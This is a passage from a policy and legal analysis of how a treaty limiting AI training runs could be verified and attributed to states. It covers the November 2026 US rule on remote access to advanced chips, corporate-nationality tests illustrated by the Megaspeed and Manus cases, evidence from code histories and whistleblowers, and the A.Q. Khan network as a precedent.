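The department now disputes that renting was always lawful. It says that the 2023 requirement already applied if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, using more than half of its total computing, and that companies in breach should report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the department's assertions about past deployments "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on them. Nvidia seems to have been using a similar threshold. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that in early November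 the company told data-centre operators to get 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies.

A test based on the developer's share of the data centre produces odd results, because the same run can fall inside or outside the test depending on how many other chips are there. If the data centre in D holds only the 40,000 chips in the worked case, the developer is its exclusive user, but if it holds 100,000, the developer has 40 per cent and falls outside the test.

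The dispute also affects how much evidence is available, because a provider that fears punishment for an old contract has less reason to share its files and may be tempted to destroy them. Offering leniency to providers that come forward would help, and Commerce has moved toward this by calling on companies to report themselves.

### The November 2026 rule as a test of whom computing is for

The US Commerce Department's new rule is based on how much computing a customer gets, not its share of the building. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 19 November, effective the same day. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large volume of computing to companies that are headquartered,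 or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

"Large" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Then:

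- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s
- 40,000 × 15,832 = 633 million TPP for the cluster in the worked case
- 633 million ÷ 12 million = about 53 times the threshold

| Arrangement | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Worked case, 40,000 H100s | 633 million | 53 |
| ByteDance and Aolani, about 36,000 B200s | 1,296 million | 108 |

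The first and last rows assume 36,000 TPP per chip, the National Law Review's approximate figure for a B200. Moonshot's contract was almost certainly above the threshold too. A B300 has about 54,000 TPP, so Moonshot could have rented at most 222 of them without exceeding the threshold. It would then have been paying about $676,000 per chip, many times the purchase price.

Passing the threshold shows only that a customer has a lot of computing power. At the speed assumed in the worked case, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and the customer might be running a finished model for its users instead of training one. The rule is useful for attribution because of how it identifies the customer.

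It counts linked data centres together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include sites with only a digital connection, if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". Five sites that trained one model together and regularly synchronised its weights would probably qualify, even if the developer rented each one in a different country.

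The rule also applies when a customer buys computing through a reseller, if the supplier knows whom the computing is for. Katten adds that the rule covers customers that train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. This scope makes sense for export control, which aims to keep certain companies from benefiting from the chips, but it would be too broad for a treaty on training runs. A company in A that buys access to a finished model has not carried out the training run, though a company that commissioned the model and set its size may well have.

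Most of the checking falls to chip suppliers and data centres. A supplier must be able to show what checks the data centre has made on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, Commerce treats this as a warning sign and presumes the supplier has "knowledge" unless the supplier resolves the matter before going ahead. By contrast, the International Court of Justice refused to presume that Albania had knowledge in *Corfu Channel*.

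However, the presumption concerns only what the supplier knows and does not identify the customer. If the cloud company in C refuses to name its customer, Nvidia has good reason to stop selling to it, but the refusal does not show that the developer comes from A. Under a treaty, a refusal could justify penalising the cloud company or cutting off its chip supply, but it would be a poor basis for accusing A.

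A data centre may buy chips for local hospitals and later rent them to a restricted developer. Commerce also treats that change of use as a transfer that needs its own licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn recipients about this. The licence requirement therefore lasts beyond the sale. It would have to under a treaty too, because the customer who breaks the limit may first rent the chips years after they are delivered.

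Suppose State A were one of the restricted countries. Nvidia would have to ask the cloud company in C about its customers, and the cloud company would have to find out who owns the subsidiary in B. Once the parent was identified, the computing would count as being for a company from A, regardless of where the chips were or where the subsidiary was registered. The rule would link the data centre to A in these two steps, using documents that the companies must collect in advance. This depends on identifying the ultimate parent correctly, which can be difficult.

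Sales that need no licence also produce some useful records. US firms are exempt from the new licences for Malaysia and four other countries, but the exporter must report each sale in a monthly report. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product and the quantity. A verifier with access to these reports could recover some of the information that licence applications would have provided.

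The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in Virginia. It also excludes computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. A recommender system and a language model can run on the same chips, so a provider that cannot see the workload has to rely on the customer's description of it. To check that description, a verifier would need computing records, which customer files usually lack.

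### Objections to making providers check

WilmerHale questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority for all of the rule. Congress gave the department power over exports of goods, software and technology, but the rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. The department's earlier advice and its support for the unfinished bill both weaken its case. It replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", because it governs the use of American hardware that was always subject to conditions. A court may have to decide. A treaty would avoid this problem, since each state that joined could pass a law giving its own regulator the power to demand customer records. But if a major host state stayed out, the others would have to fall back on conditions attached to the chips, as the United States has done.

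Providers object to the work. They must investigate who owns their customers, and sometimes their customers' customers, and keep checking for changes. The threshold is also low, at less than half of what an abandoned 2025 US rule would have let each customer receive per year without a licence. But a provider that rents out 758 H100s is already negotiating a contract worth millions of dollars a year, and a few questions about ownership add little work. ChinaTalk reports that Commerce expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, but this excludes customers that providers check and clear.

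A treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP could spare many of them. Even if each chip did 6 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a customer would need about 5,300 H100s to reach the limit within a year, seven times as many as the US threshold allows. Drafters could therefore set a higher threshold if they also required checks on smaller customers that stayed for several years.

Host states have their own reasons to resist. The American rule restricts whom companies in Malaysia or Indonesia may serve, though neither country's parliament voted for it. Commerce also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls, so a host could be penalized for a private company's contract. Host states may already be affected. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Reportedly Freezes AI Chip Shipments to Southeast Asian Countries*, citing the Financial Times,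 reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping some advanced servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A person familiar with the freeze described it as a stopgap until Washington clarified the terms for future sales.

Host countries would have less reason to object if they had agreed to the rule and it applied to developers from every country. They could also collect the records through their own regulators, as Malaysia intends to do for the largest customers of its data centres. The verifier would then depend on the host's honesty, so it would want the right to compare the host's records with the provider's.

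A developer could stay below the US threshold by renting from many providers. If each supplied 757 H100s, just under the threshold, the developer would need 53 providers to assemble the cluster in the worked case, or eleven if it was willing to take a year to perform the first 10^26 FLOP. The rule on linked data centres covers this in principle, but each provider would see only one modest customer sending encrypted data elsewhere, and might not know that ten other providers were supplying the same developer.

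No provider can detect that alone. The remedy is for providers to report even customers whose capacity is well below the threshold to a central register, which would add up the capacity held by companies with the same ultimate parent. Eleven subsidiaries with 757 chips each would then appear as one customer with 8,327. The register would not link unrelated front companies, but the developer would have to find, fund and trust all eleven. The companies would also struggle to explain why, if they were unrelated, they were exchanging a terabyte of data with one another every half-hour.

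Customers have good reasons to want privacy. A list of who rents how many chips is valuable to competitors, and under the American rule some of that information goes to the chip supplier, which may also sell to those competitors. Login records and support requests also show researchers' names and habits. A regulator in an unfriendly country could use these records to identify people to recruit or threaten.

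Much of this harm is avoidable, because different records are needed at different times. Before a contract begins, a regulator needs to know only who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing it will use. An independent auditor could check those facts and give the chip supplier a yes or no. The provider could keep records of payments, logins and support requests under seal for several years, and open them only if a verifier had other evidence of a prohibited run, such as unexplained chip-hours on a cluster. The provider would still have to preserve these records, so the agreement should make destroying them a breach in itself.

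## Evidence of corporate control and of who directs the researchers

In the worked case, the cloud company's files lead to a subsidiary in State B. The verifier must still find out who controls that subsidiary, who instructed the researchers, and whether a government directed or backed either of them. Investigators can partly answer the first question from company registers, but for the other two they need internal company documents and people who are willing to talk.

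### Five tests of a company's nationality

A company's nationality depends on which rule a court or regulator applies. The *Barcelona Traction* ruling tied a company to its state of registration. The case concerned a company registered in Canada that supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, most of whom it said were Belgian. The claim failed because the right to protect the company belonged to Canada. The ruling addressed which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf. A tribunal deciding which state must answer for a company's conduct could apply the same test but is not obliged to.

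Registration is the easiest test to apply because a single certificate shows where a company is registered. It is also the easiest for a developer to manipulate, because setting up a company in another country can take a few days.

A firm's **place of management** is where its senior people actually make decisions. To establish it, a verifier would need board minutes, diaries, travel records and emails. Minutes alone are not enough, because directors can make decisions in one country and fly to another four times a year to sign them.

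Testing for majority ownership requires the share register of every company in the chain and some assurance that the registered shareholders are not nominees, who hold shares on somebody else's behalf. If the parent company is publicly traded and has investors in fifty countries, the test may not identify any state.

To find the **ultimate parent**, investigators follow the chain of control upwards until they reach a company that no other company controls. Group accounts usually help, because a company that controls others generally has to combine their accounts with its own.

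**Contracts or voting rights** can give someone control of a company without majority ownership. If a founder holds 15 per cent of the shares, and each of those carries ten votes while every other share carries one, the founder has about 64 per cent of the votes. Shareholder agreements can also let a minority owner appoint the directors, and a loan agreement may give the lender a veto over large decisions. These agreements are rarely public.

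If the parent in A owns the whole subsidiary, registration points to B and the other four tests point to A. Suppose instead that a fund from State E paid for most of the run in return for 60 per cent of the subsidiary. The parent kept the other 40 per cent and the right to appoint most of the directors and choose what the subsidiary trains.

| Test, applied to the subsidiary | Parent in A owns all of it | Fund from E owns 60 per cent |
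|---|---|---|
| Registration | B | B |
| Place of management | A, if the parent's executives run it | A, if the parent's executives run it |
| Majority ownership | A | E |
| Ultimate parent | A | E by shares, A by control |
| Contract or voting rights | A | A |

The fourth row shows why an agreement that relies on the term "ultimate parent" has to define it. If the term means the company at the top of the chain of share ownership, a developer can shift responsibility to E by selling a majority stake while still making all the decisions.

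The control test comes closest to identifying who decided to carry out a training run, but the developer holds most of the evidence it requires. A verifier would do better to apply all five tests and investigate any disagreement between them, since a company registered in one state and run from another should be able to explain why.

The last company in the chain usually has a beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. Many countries now keep registers of beneficial owners, but these often list only people who hold more than about 25 per cent, so five partners with 20 per cent each might not appear. The registers also rely heavily on what companies declare. Investigators can check a declaration by finding out who paid for the shares, who receives the profits and who can sign for the bank account.

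### Megaspeed's records and the people behind them

A share register may establish little about who controls a company, as the case of Megaspeed shows. US investigators suspect this Singapore cloud company of helping Chinese companies obtain restricted Nvidia chips. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), it dates from 2015 and was called 7Road International until March 2023. It belonged to 7Road, a Chinese gaming group. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* reports that 7Road sold it that month to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, joined the board, and the company took its present name the next day. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025* (2026) notes that the research group C4ADS concluded from corporate records that she became the controlling shareholder then.

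She left the board in November 2023. Swiftdata, a Singapore company less than a month old, became the sole shareholder. Its owner, the Singapore citizen Tan Yong Pong, is now the only director of both companies. Since then, registration, majority ownership and the ultimate parent have all pointed to Singapore.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, however, says that Huang remained Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers after she left the board. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. If both are right, she helped control the company for about 21 months without registered shares or a board seat.

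The place of management is harder to establish. The Business Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* describes a visit to Swiftdata's registered office in November 2026. The co-founder of an interior design firm there said that his firm had been the only occupant for more than four years and that he had never heard of Swiftdata. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions* reports that Megaspeed's affiliates in five other countries share a director whose listed home address is a newsagent's shop in rural Australia. The woman who runs the shop told Reuters that he was based in Shanghai. A verifier would therefore have to look elsewhere for the people making the decisions. The addresses are not evidence of smuggling, since many lawful companies use an address where nobody works.

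Megaspeed's accounts show that its assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, while its liabilities grew from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion. Liabilities therefore financed nearly all of the growth, and the creditors may have had more influence than the registered shareholder. Abbugao, Ng and colleagues report in *Spies and silicon chips* that a Malaysian subsidiary pledged assets in 2024 to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company linked through its parent to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The pledge was security against a breach of contract, which would normally give Apex a claim on the assets after a breach but no right to run the business. To show control, investigators would need to obtain the contract and look for a power to choose customers, reserve the chips or replace managers.

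Trade records raise a similar question about Huang. The Straits Times named VFO, a Hong Kong company she owned at the time, as a supplier of computer equipment to Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Of 105 trade entries, 90 name the Indonesian subsidiary as the buyer and 10 name Speedmatrix, the Malaysian one. An entry is not necessarily a separate shipment, and such dealings can be legal. In April 2025 she transferred her shares in VFO to another company in the British Virgin Islands, whose beneficial owner is unknown. It shares an address with Huang Le Limited, but that is weak evidence of common ownership because agents there register many unrelated companies at one address.

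In the year to June 2025, Speedmatrix also received over 200 shipments of Nvidia products that the US restricts from sale to China, according to trade records cited by The New York Times and repeated in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. These imports into Malaysia do not show that any of the products went on to China.

Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which also describes 7Road as backed by state investors. The share register shows only that since November 2023 Megaspeed's sole direct shareholder has been a Singapore company with a Singaporean owner. US officials suspected that Chinese companies received the chips or the use of them. They could be right even if the register is accurate, because a company with no Chinese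 shareholders can still have Chinese customers, creditors or managers.

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the following month, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Mint. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-regulated goods. The department cited a significant risk of diversion, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates*. It can act on such a risk without proving a crime. Alibaba calls Apex's inclusion a mistake and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

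Singapore's police have been investigating since February 2025. A year later, they concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed offences over possibly inaccurate declarations about servers, according to a ministry statement reported in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. But they gave her a stern warning because they judged that she had supplied inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

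Singapore could not check the declarations from its own records alone, because the servers came from the United States and went on to Malaysia. It repeatedly asked US authorities for help getting information from the supplier, Super Micro, and says it has received little. The United States was investigating the same company and had strong reason to want the information, so a verifier should not expect better cooperation between states that suspect each other.

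Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that his country had not opened an investigation, because nobody had shown the ministry evidence of a breach of Malaysian law. Megaspeed had said in December 2025 that inspections by several institutions, including the ministry, found no illicit transfers. The ministry had not confirmed this when The Business Times asked.

By late November 2026, no authority had announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The company has hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Megaspeed, firm central to Jensen Huang's scandal, pledges to cooperate* (2026). A verifier would want to repeat part of the count because Megaspeed is paying for it.

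### The US rule on companies that listed parties own

At present, Entity List restrictions on a company do not automatically cover its unlisted subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule, which the Commerce Department published in September 2025, would extend them to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that listed parties' stakes are combined, so the rule would cover a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another.

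Coverage also passes down a chain of companies. Suppose a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, which owns half of a fourth. The listed company's economic share of the fourth is 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), but the rule covers the fourth because the third is covered and owns half of it. A listed company that owns 49 per cent of a firm also has a 49 per cent economic share of that firm's wholly owned subsidiary, but the rule covers neither the firm nor the subsidiary if no other listed party holds shares.

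The rule is not in force. Commerce suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals in return, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the department extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without changing the text. The rule will return after that date unless the department acts again. A treaty verifier would not want its ownership test to depend on a trade negotiation.

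Because the Affiliates Rule is suspended, Commerce had to name each company in the Megaspeed listing, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and the Indonesian and Thai affiliates. The published names do not include the Australian affiliate, although its filing gives the Singapore company as its shareholder. If the rule were in force, it would cover the Australian affiliate automatically, provided Megaspeed still owns at least half of it. It would not cover the Delaware affiliate, because the rule applies only to foreign companies.

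For attribution, the larger gap is that the rule depends on ownership rather than control. It does not cover a subsidiary if a listed company appoints every director but holds only 40 per cent of the shares. If a treaty copied the rule, the parent in A would fall outside it in the version of the worked case where the fund from E holds 60 per cent. A drafter could add control by votes or contract as an alternative ground, but this would lead to more disputes, because a regulator can add up percentages faster than it can interpret a shareholder agreement.

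An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. This rule would be worth copying unchanged in a treaty, so that a developer would gain nothing by hiding the size of a stake.

### Manus and the limits of moving abroad

A developer can also change the results of these tests by relocating. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). It also moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion.

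In April 2026, China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus, which had already closed. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* also reports that in March the authorities barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country. Manus said in August that it would become independent again, which China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) describes as a rare unwinding of a cross-border technology deal. By September the founders were back in control. It is less clear who will own the shares, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about the Chinese company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

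The Manus case shows that a government can keep a great deal of power over a company after the company has moved its registration, management and most of its staff, though it does not show that China directed what Manus built. In the worked case, suppose the developer had moved its headquarters from A to B a month before the run. A would say that the company was no longer its own. If A's authorities could still detain the founders or undo a sale, a verifier could reply that they also had the means to stop a training run. This matters for a duty to prevent because Yugoslavia's actual influence counted against it in the Bosnia Genocide case.

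A company's nationality can also change within months. Judged by where its ultimate parent was headquartered, Manus would have counted as Chinese in early 2025, Singaporean that autumn, American in early 2026 and probably Singaporean again by September. A 108-day training run could easily span one of those changes. Investigators therefore need dated registers and contracts, and should look first at who controlled the company when someone decided to exceed the limit.

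### Who gave the researchers their instructions

Corporate control shows who was able to direct a run, and evidence from the staff can show who did. ByteDance, for example, has its headquarters in Beijing, plans to use chips in Malaysia, and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. No published account appears to describe how those teams divide decisions with headquarters. If a prohibited run took place on the Malaysian chips, an investigator would have to work out which of four offices in three countries was in charge.

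Code histories are probably the best place to begin. Programmers keep their code in version-control software, which records each change with its author, date and often the name of the colleague who approved it. In Git, the most common system, the identifier of each change depends on all the changes before it, so editing an old entry alters every later identifier. The names and dates are less secure because they come from the programmer's own computer, and anyone can enter a false one unless the company requires cryptographic signatures. Investigators should compare them with the records of the server that received the code.

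A single line could settle the worked case. Suppose again that the model has a trillion parameters, and that its configuration file originally set the training data at 16 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate:

- 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (16 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just within the limit
- 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (25 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half as much again as the limit allows

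With a limit of 16 trillion tokens, the job would have stopped after about 69 days. If somebody raised the limit to 25 trillion on day 65, that change turned a lawful run into a prohibited one, and the edit history should show which account made it and when.

The engineer in E who typed the number may have done so because a manager in A asked for it, so the investigator has to follow the **chain of instruction** upwards through code reviews, task lists, messages and budget approvals. Spending limits are especially helpful because large companies usually set out in writing how much each manager may commit. If the head of a local team can approve $5 million and the extra 39 days of computing cost about $75 million, either somebody more senior approved the spending or somebody broke the company's rules.

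In the ByteDance example, most of the code might come from Singapore and most of the reviews from San Jose, while a committee in Beijing approved the computing budget. Counting engineers or logins would then misidentify the office directing the work. But if the committee approved only a yearly total and let the Singapore team choose the models, the Singapore team decided to break the limit, though the parent might still be at fault for poor supervision.

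Access records show who could control the training run. The developer's sign-on system is more informative than the cloud provider's because it links each account to an employee, a job title and a manager. An investigator would separate the accounts that could start, extend or stop the run from those that could only read its results. Of the few dozen people who might have watched the training curves, perhaps only five could have stopped the run. Shared accounts weaken this evidence. Automation does too, because a program may have restarted the run each time it failed.

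Investigators can use interviews to learn what the records mean. Interviews are most useful when people are questioned separately about facts that documents can confirm, such as who attended a meeting or why a number changed. Some researchers may not know that the run was illegal. Someone who spent months fixing the data pipeline, for example, may never have seen how much computation the run used in total. Senior staff know more, but they have more to lose, and their employer's lawyers will probably have prepared them.

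Having staff in several countries helps the verifier. Police in E can question a researcher who lives there without A's permission, and in the ByteDance example American courts could order employees in San Jose and Seattle to testify. The developer would find it difficult to keep its account consistent across countries. A researcher with family in A might still refuse to speak for fear of reprisals by A's government.

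**Whistleblowers** can point investigators to a run that nobody else has noticed. Wasil and colleagues include them among their ten detection methods. Suppose each person who understands the breach has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 50 such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent, and with 200 it is about 87 per cent. The real chances may be far lower, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not independent, and because a developer can keep the total size of the run from all but a handful of staff. If only five people understand the breach, the calculated chance falls to about 5 per cent.

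A whistleblower may be mistaken, hold a grudge or work for a rival government, so the most useful reports contain details that investigators can check, such as the name of the training job, the date of a restart or a hash of the weights. Several accurate details that were never public would show that the source had access to the run, but not that the source is right about who ordered it.

### What the nationality of the staff proves

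International law does not attribute the acts of private citizens to their state, although people will suspect state A if the company's offices are scattered and most of its researchers are citizens of A. The researchers' citizenship is also poor evidence of who controls the company.

Researchers' nationalities are weak evidence of who directs a project, because large AI companies recruit from the same few countries. Suppose citizens of country A make up 40 per cent of the researchers on projects directed from A and 30 per cent on projects directed from elsewhere. Finding one researcher from A should then raise the odds that the project was directed from A by a factor of only 40 ÷ 30, or about 1.3. A second or third researcher from A adds less, because people recruit former classmates and colleagues. A signed instruction from an executive in A would be much stronger evidence than the nationalities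 of the entire staff.

Nationality matters for a different reason if the agreement requires states to stop their nationals from taking part in prohibited runs. A researcher's citizenship then shows which state should investigate or prosecute that person. A could have a duty to stop its citizens in E from taking part even if the developer had no connection with A. A verifier that treated citizenship as a sign of loyalty would alienate the people whose testimony it needed most.

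The same caution applies to suspicions about a single executive. US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies it, Singapore says she was not under investigation for espionage, and the US investigation has not established it. Even a proven link would have to concern the conduct in question. An agent's reporting on a supplier is not evidence that the agent's government ordered a particular training run.

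### Signs that a government controls a company

Owners control a company to make its business decisions, but a government may get what it wants from the company in other ways. To attribute the run to A, a verifier has to satisfy the effective-control test or show that A ordered the run. Most signs of government influence fall short of that, though several would help prove that A knew of the run or could have stopped it.

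**State shareholdings** prove that the government has votes and usually that it receives information, but not that it used those votes to direct this run. Investigators also need to check which company the state invested in and when. State investors backed 7Road, but 7Road sold the Singapore company in March 2023, so their investment is weak evidence of who controlled Megaspeed in 2025.

A **golden share** is a small holding with special rights, such as a veto or a seat on the board. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed entity took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. One director in three cannot order a training run, but a veto shows that the government could have blocked a decision that came before the board. If the minutes record that the director appointed by state A heard about the plan to exceed 10^26 FLOP and did not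 object, A will find it hard to deny that it knew. Such minutes would be strong evidence that A failed to prevent the run, but much weaker evidence that A directed it.

**Party committees** are harder to assess. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and China's company law requires companies to accommodate its activities. In state-owned companies, the committee discusses major decisions and has real authority over them. In private companies, its role ranges from organising social events to meeting regularly with management. Because so many companies have a committee, its existence is almost no evidence of state control. Minutes showing that it approved a training budget would be valuable, but the verifier would still have to show that the committee was acting for the state, since the party and the government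 are formally separate.

**Procurement** can be evidence of anything from ordinary trade to a direct order, depending on the contract. If A's defence ministry bought access to the finished model, it was a customer. If it signed a contract before the run that required training on 25 trillion tokens, paid as the work progressed and sent officials to approve each stage, the contract is close to an instruction. In an intermediate case, a ministry might specify performance that the developer could reach only by breaking the limit. Investigators would then ask whether officials knew that, and might find the answer in the developer's bid.

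**Legal compulsion** is the evidence of state control that commentators most often overstate. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to put its contracts first, and the CLOUD Act can require American providers to hand over data they keep abroad. Such laws prove only that a government could compel a company to act. If that were enough for attribution, almost every state would be responsible for almost everything its companies did. An order that officials served on the developer and the developer obeyed would directly prove an instruction.

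In the Manus case, China used its legal powers and the sale collapsed, but the order concerned who could own the company. A verifier could cite the order to show that China had power over the company in April 2026, but not that China chose the company's research.

Compulsion is difficult to rule out because some laws forbid a company to reveal that it has received a government order. A search of the parent's files in A might therefore find nothing even if an order existed. Investigators could still look for the effects of an order. If the developer had planned to stop at 16 trillion tokens, had no commercial reason to continue, and extended the run two days after its directors met officials from A's security ministry, a tribunal might infer that the state had instructed it to continue. A's government could weaken that inference by producing its own record of the meeting. If it refused, the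 tribunal would have to decide how much weight to give the refusal.

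## Earlier cases of activities spread across several states

No court appears to have ruled on a training run split between countries. But governments have long dealt with smugglers, satellite companies, shipowners and miners whose offices, equipment and staff are in different states, and have tried several ways of deciding which state should be responsible for them.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the state laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He also sold the technology abroad through private middlemen. According to *AQ Khan Redux*, by the British defence institute RUSI, Libya ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The plant needed about a million parts.

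The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) gives a detailed account of who did what, but it relies heavily on the statements of Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, Khan's middleman, who had reasons to shift the blame.

| Place | Party | Alleged part in the Libyan order |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan | Negotiated with Libya; sent some centrifuges and uranium by air |
| Dubai | Tahir, a Sri Lankan, and several trading firms | Placed the order for parts, received them and shipped them on |
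| Malaysia | Scope, an engineering company with about 30 permanent staff | Made parts worth about 13 million ringgit |
| Singapore | Subsidiary of a German metal company | Sold 300 tonnes of aluminium that needed no licence |
| Switzerland | Urs Tinner, his father and his brother | Supplied machines; Urs worked at the Malaysian factory as a consultant |
| Turkey | Two businessmen | Supplied castings and electrical equipment |

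The network began to collapse on 4 October 2003, when officials searched a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto. They seized five containers bound for Libya, and the wooden boxes inside had Scope's logo on them. Five weeks later, American and British intelligence officers took the matter to the Malaysian police.

The police listed nine kinds of seized parts, 25,442 pieces in total. Malaysia's nuclear experts could not confirm from photographs that the parts were for centrifuges, because other industries use similar ones. They needed to know about the network before they could tell what the parts were for. The factory's files were little help because Tinner had taken back his drawings and deleted the copies on the computer there. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his personnel file.

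The delivery papers could have misled an investigator too. One packing list named Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company, but the goods went to a different Dubai firm on Tinner's instructions. Fox News reported at the time that Scope had made its parts for Gulf Technical Industries, while the police wrote that all four shipments went to a third firm, Aryash Trading Company. The police found no document showing that Scope had sent anything to Libya.

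Malaysia denied that it or Scope had broken any rule. The police argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty controlled nuclear material but not these components, that Malaysia had not signed the additional protocol on nuclear equipment, and that Malaysian law did not cover the parts either. They added that most of the people involved were Europeans, whose governments had accepted stricter rules. A spokeswoman for Scope's parent company told the Taipei Times (2004) that its contracts protected it against customers' illegal activity, but that it did not check customers' backgrounds or ask what its products were for.

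Pakistan said that Khan had acted alone. He said on television in February 2004 that no government official had authorised his sales. President Musharraf pardoned him in return for his cooperation and kept him under house arrest, according to the US research group NTI. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him in person. In 2008 Khan changed his story and said that the army had known about a shipment to North Korea. How much the government knew is still disputed.

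Pakistan could have been responsible for Khan's actions even if he had no orders. He headed a state laboratory, so he might have been acting in an official capacity, and a state is responsible for what its officials do in that capacity even when they disobey orders. Tahir told police that Khan had him ship two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in the mid-1990s, for about $3 million in cash. If the centrifuges belonged to the laboratory, the sale would be hard to describe as purely private. But Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a claimant would have struggled to identify an obligation it had broken. Libya and Iran had joined, and they, rather than Pakistan, had to answer to the International Atomic Energy Agency for hiding nuclear work from its inspectors.

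What happened to the individuals depended heavily on where they were. Pakistan never tried Khan. Dawn reported in February 2004 that Malaysia had declined to say what would happen to Tahir, and Malaysia then held him without trial until 2008. A German court convicted one engineer that year, and a South African court gave another a suspended sentence. The Tinners reached a plea agreement in Switzerland in 2012 and served no further time in prison. They had worked with American intelligence, and the Swiss government had ordered the destruction of files in the case. A verifier of AI agreements may face the same difficulty if a witness has worked with an intelligence agency and a government therefore has reasons to keep evidence out of court.

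### A duty on every state to control private actors

In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. It required all states to give no support to private actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against such activity, and to set up domestic controls, including on exports and goods in transit. As Chatham House explains in a legal briefing, the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to make binding rules. The resolution therefore also bound states that had not joined the weapons treaties.

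The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without a state's lawful authority, which is how Pakistan described Khan. A government that blames a rogue scientist must now also show what laws and controls it had to stop him. Malaysia could no longer use its lack of a relevant law as an excuse, because that lack would itself breach the resolution.
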